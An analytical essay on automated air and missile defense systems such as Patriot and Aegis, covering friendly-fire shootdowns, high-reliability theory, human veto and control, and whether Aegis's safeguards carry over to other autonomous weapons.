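After this shootdown, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. On April 2 one unit's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from another Patriot radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Two missiles launched immediately and shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

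Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%. Scharre gets 25% by adding an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot crews successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces, so the automation did the main job the Army wanted it for.

Patriot's designers had written its rules years earlier, and they had borrowed the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly jets fly. Hawley calls the result "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army made crews less able to catch mistakes by cutting their training and putting less experienced soldiers at the consoles. Its investigators later found a culture of "trusting the system without question".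 Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

He told Scharre that the Navy was different. Its leaders in the Aegis community were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes, and they had paid for better training. Aegis crews also got steady feedback from operating around the world, while deployed Patriot crews did little but watch their screens. The Army judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which gave them a reason to keep the training easy.

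This contrast is informative, but the evidence behind it is uneven. Scharre learned about Patriot from investigations of its worst failures in combat, and about current Aegis practice largely from the head of the Navy's school and a simulator demonstration. An Army officer at a Patriot school might also have impressed a visitor in 2002, before those failures.

The F/A-18 shootdown also shows a weakness that Aegis shares. A Patriot launcher on standby was much like an Aegis ship with its Fire Inhibit Switch at red. The Army had added a human step before launch, but the officer who took that step did not realize it would fire the weapon. A tactical action officer could make the same mistake by turning the key to green after forgetting about an active Auto-Special statement. The switch protects against software faults, but the officer still has to know which statements are active. Aegis captains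 control activation more tightly than Patriot units did, which should help, but three people on watch aboard the Stark misunderstood their captain's readiness condition.

### Are Aegis crews a high-reliability organization?

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can run such systems safely for long. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that serious failures are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part spreads before people can step in. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the first chain of failures took 13 seconds.

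Other researchers point to "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Their staff are highly trained, worry constantly about failure and learn from near misses. Scharre's best example is the Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then began checking every critical part throughout a submarine's life, and as of 2003 it had not lost a submarine certified under the program. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 over those 40 years. Submarines also improved in other ways, which may explain part of the difference.

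In 2018, Scharre put the Aegis community in the same group, partly because it had gone nearly 30 years without another accident like the Vincennes shootdown. Six years later, the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet.

One shootdown does not refute Scharre, since under high-reliability theory accidents are rare but still possible. The events leading up to it are stronger evidence against his view. The Gettysburg's crew kept resetting a failing IFF system without telling the strike group, and had little practice with the jets it was protecting. A high-reliability organization would have treated each IFF failure as a warning. At least one Aegis crew therefore lacked the habits that Scharre credited to the whole community.

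Scharre had his own doubts about whether those habits could survive a war. Crews learn mostly from peacetime experience and cannot rehearse everything that combat will bring. They also face an enemy trying to make the system fail, a problem that nuclear power plants and air traffic controllers don't usually have.

Outsiders also have little data for checking Aegis's safety record. When the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American nuclear arsenal's good safety record, he expected high-reliability theory to explain it but found a long series of close calls. Nobody outside the Navy can study Aegis this way, because the Navy does not publish how often a doctrine statement wrongly matched an aircraft while the key was at red, or how often a crew stopped a bad shot.

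Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, found that major failures of air defense systems often led to more openness, with more people speaking up and more reports on how the systems worked, according to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. Outsiders therefore know Aegis mainly from accident investigations and official demonstrations, and much less from its routine use.

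Even a perfect public record would be weak evidence that automatic fire is safe, because captains use it so rarely. As with tests of doctrine statements, T hours without an error only put the error rate below about 3/T per hour. To take invented figures, suppose 80 Aegis ships had operated for 30 years without a wrong automatic shot. Those roughly 21 million hours would put the rate below about one error in 7 million hours. But if each ship had automatic fire live for only ten hours a year, the total would be 24,000 hours, which would only put the rate below about one error in 8,000 hours. Rare use makes Aegis safer, but it also makes the safety of automatic fire much harder to demonstrate. It also weakens the premise about constant practice, since crews get most of their daily experience with automatic fire switched off.

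### Is a veto enough?

Singer argued in 2009 that automation had left people with only a veto in many engagements, and that military personnel were often unwilling to use it against a computer's faster judgment. If he was right, an Aegis crew that can stop an Auto-Special shot has less control than it appears to.

The sailors at Dahlgren kept a hand on the key and destroyed a missile in flight, but Galluch had ordered them to do it. Their action therefore doesn't show whether a crew will overrule the computer when it is wrong and nobody has told them so. No published account seems to describe an Aegis crew doing that under Auto-Special.

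Research on automation partly supports Singer. Hawley found that people are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and he called expecting them to do so reliably "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. A general who asked for his help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Aegis crews avoid some of the boredom by leaving automatic fire off until they expect a fight, but by then they may be too busy to supervise it well.

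Crews can also veto too often. Hawley warned that operators who distrust the automation and hold it back could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. Turning the key to red disables all the ship's weapons, so a captain wouldn't want a tactical action officer who did that at every doubt.

A stronger reply to Singer is that people exercise most of the control earlier, when they write the rule and decide to turn it on. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a general version of this view. He argues that militaries can permissibly use weapons with no live human oversight if people limit the operation and the targets beforehand, and that doing so keeps control and responsibility clear. On this view, the veto is a useful backup, and the fact that crews seldom use it is less of a concern.

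How convincing this is depends on what a person could contribute in the last few seconds. Deciding in advance probably gives up very little against a sea-skimming missile when the ship has 19 seconds left to launch, because the missile's speed and height already set it apart from an airliner and nobody has time to find out more. It gives up a great deal against an unknown aircraft ten minutes away, since a person could check flight schedules, call another ship or watch whether the aircraft turns.

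### The accepted standard of human control

The most developed criticism comes from Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defense systems from around the world and studied five shootdowns in detail: the Vincennes case, the two Patriot cases, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automating air defense have lowered the standard of human control that militaries accept. Designers automated one task at a time, often in software updates, and operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems in the catalogue take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Militaries got used to giving operators only a few seconds to veto an attack, and Bode and Watts think this has become a norm, a shared sense of what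 is appropriate that nobody wrote down or debated. They worry that it will undercut any treaty that requires "meaningful human control".

The five shootdowns are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. All of them are failures, so they cannot show how often human control works. Nobody has publicly established, also, whether the launchers that destroyed the two later airliners were in automatic mode, and Bode and Watts think the one near Tehran was probably in manual. Its operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach his superiors. That case supports a broader point about rushed operators with poor information, but a ban on automatic fire might not have saved the plane.

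The Pentagon's exemption for supervised ship defense is better evidence for the claim about norms. It is close to an official statement that this degree of control is acceptable, although it is a written policy rather than an unstated practice.

Defenders of Aegis can reply that incoming missiles leave little time to decide. A crew that insisted on deliberating over each sea-skimmer would lose the ship. Bode and Watts see the demand for speed as partly self-fulfilling, since each gain in reaction time encourages more automation. That may be true of the arms race as a whole, but it doesn't give a captain with 19 seconds to respond any more time.

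They propose three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices. An Aegis crew should do fairly well on the first because it wrote the rules, although the Gettysburg's watch team did not know that its IFF was failing. Understanding the situation is harder, as both mistaken shootdowns showed. Crews would struggle most with questioning the system's choices, because the Auto-Special shot at Dahlgren took only three to five seconds. A treaty that applied this last condition to every shot would probably rule out Auto-Special in the attacks it is meant for.

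Bode and Watts disagree with Wood mainly about when control has to happen. They regard the interaction between person and machine at the point of use as decisive, and would not accept careful work beforehand as a substitute.

Their criticism holds even if the Navy runs Aegis safely and very well. Another military could cite Aegis as proof that a veto window of a few seconds is acceptable, then copy the veto without the training, the review boards or the cautious captains. This is probably the biggest risk in calling Aegis a model.

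Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument from air defense to loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used one, the Kargu-2, to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer said that an operator fully controls its missions, but had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". If a company can describe the same weapon both ways, a promise to keep a human in the loop is difficult to check.

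Bode bases her analysis partly on the Vincennes case and treats air defense as a worrying precedent. Governments can cite the same precedent to justify autonomous weapons, and Türkiye came close to doing so when it argued for self-protection functions in the UN talks. Watts, another critic, urged the British government in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in widespread use and that existing practice has lessons for policy.

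### Rules that nobody wrote

An Aegis doctrine statement is a list of conditions, so someone can check a track against it and work out whether the ship will fire. A neural network that recognizes targets in images has no such list, because it learns from examples. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that some loitering munitions already use computer vision to help recognize targets, usually with human approval before they attack.

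Scharre describes experiments in which researchers generated images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but that neural networks identified as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, concluded in 2017 that nobody could know how such a network would respond to every possible input. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but the Aegis model depends on captains knowing what they have approved, and a lower error rate does not give them a rule they can read.

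One answer is to put fixed rules around the learned part. These rules can limit the damage from a bad classifier, but only for targets they exclude. Suppose a neural network filled in the "identity" field of the invented doctrine statement from earlier, and every other condition stayed the same. The altitude limit would still protect Flight 655 if the network mislabeled it, but nothing would protect the friendly jet with the dead transponder.

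Doctrine statements work well for missile defense because a few simple measurements separate most missiles from most airliners. They would work much less well on land, where a tank and a farm tractor can move at the same speed along the same road, so telling them apart would depend almost entirely on the classifier. A commander could still limit the area, the time and the number of attacks. These limits reduce how many mistakes a weapon can make, but they don't make any single attack more accurate.

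Crews could test a learned system as they test doctrine statements, with the weapons disabled. They would have to repeat the tests after each retraining, since a network that learns from new examples may behave differently on old ones. An enemy might also find inputs that fool the system and hold them back until a war.

### An Aegis ship with nobody aboard

Scharre asked Galluch what he thought of an Aegis ship operating without human supervision. Galluch said, "I don't have a lot of good answers for that." It was the only question in the four-hour interview that he could not answer immediately.

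He then began to work out how the Navy might come to trust such a ship. It would have to "build a little, test a little", using detailed computer models, real-world tests and live firings. Even so, he expected "a Vincennes-like response" at first, and he said that understanding Aegis had taken 30 years. His hesitation suggests that people are so basic to how the Navy uses the system that an experienced captain had never considered leaving them out, though it does not prove that an uncrewed Aegis is impossible.

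For Scharre, the important question is how much damage a weapon can do before a person can step in. A rough upper limit is:

wrong shots = time until someone intervenes / time per shot, up to the number of missiles aboard

Suppose a ship fires every five seconds. If a fault makes friendly aircraft look hostile and the crew turns the key to stop it after 30 seconds, the ship can fire six missiles. With nobody aboard and no radio contact, a ship with 90 missiles could fire them all in seven and a half minutes if enough tracks matched. The ship would fire far fewer missiles at a single mislabeled jet, but a fault in its own IFF could affect every friendly aircraft in range.

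The problem gets worse when many machines run the same software. Hawley told Scharre that someone else at the console in a friendly-fire incident might have judged the situation differently. But the machines would all make the same mistake.

People can be present and alert and still have no control over an automated system, which is a good argument for copying the Fire Inhibit Switch. In 2012 the stock-trading firm Knight Capital started a new automated system that kept repeating orders it had already completed. Its engineers were there and knew something was wrong, but they had not built a way to shut the system off. By the time they stopped it 45 minutes later, it had made four million trades and lost the company $460 million.

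An uncrewed ship could have a switch that someone operates by radio, but its designers would have to decide what happens if an enemy jams the signal. The switch could go to red, which would leave the ship unable to defend itself, or stay at green, which would let it keep firing with nobody watching. Red seems the better choice for most uncrewed vessels, because losing one costs money but kills no crew. But the enemy would then know that jamming disarms the ship, and a navy that could not accept this would be under pressure to choose green.

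### Which features carry over

| Feature of Aegis | What another weapon would need | Where it is hardest to copy |
|---|---|---|
| The crew writes rules for each mission | Conditions that the unit can read, measure and change | Systems that recognize targets by learning from examples |
| The crew tests the rules on arrival with weapons disabled | A mode that records what the weapon would have attacked | Enemy territory that nobody can observe beforehand |
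| Automatic fire is normally off, and a senior officer turns it on | Written authority and a default of "off" | Small weapons that junior soldiers use in large numbers |
| A hardware switch stops every launch | A physical cutoff that people can reach in time | Weapons out of radio contact |
| Crews work with the system constantly | Regular use among real civilian and friendly traffic | Munitions that stay in storage until a war |

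Aegis is a good model for defensive weapons that have a crew aboard and targets that simple measurements can identify. Land-based missile defense is the closest match, and Patriot would probably have been safer in 2003 with rules that its units could adjust. A loitering munition over a city has almost none of these advantages. Its operators could still adopt the written authority, the default of "off" and strict limits on time and area. These safeguards are worth having, but they would give the operators less control than an Aegis captain has.

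Any military can buy equipment like Aegis's key and red light, but it is harder to copy the people who use it. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews that the system could be wrong, but by Hawley's account in 2017 it had not made their training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. In tests that did not follow the script, they still made mistakes like those of 2003.
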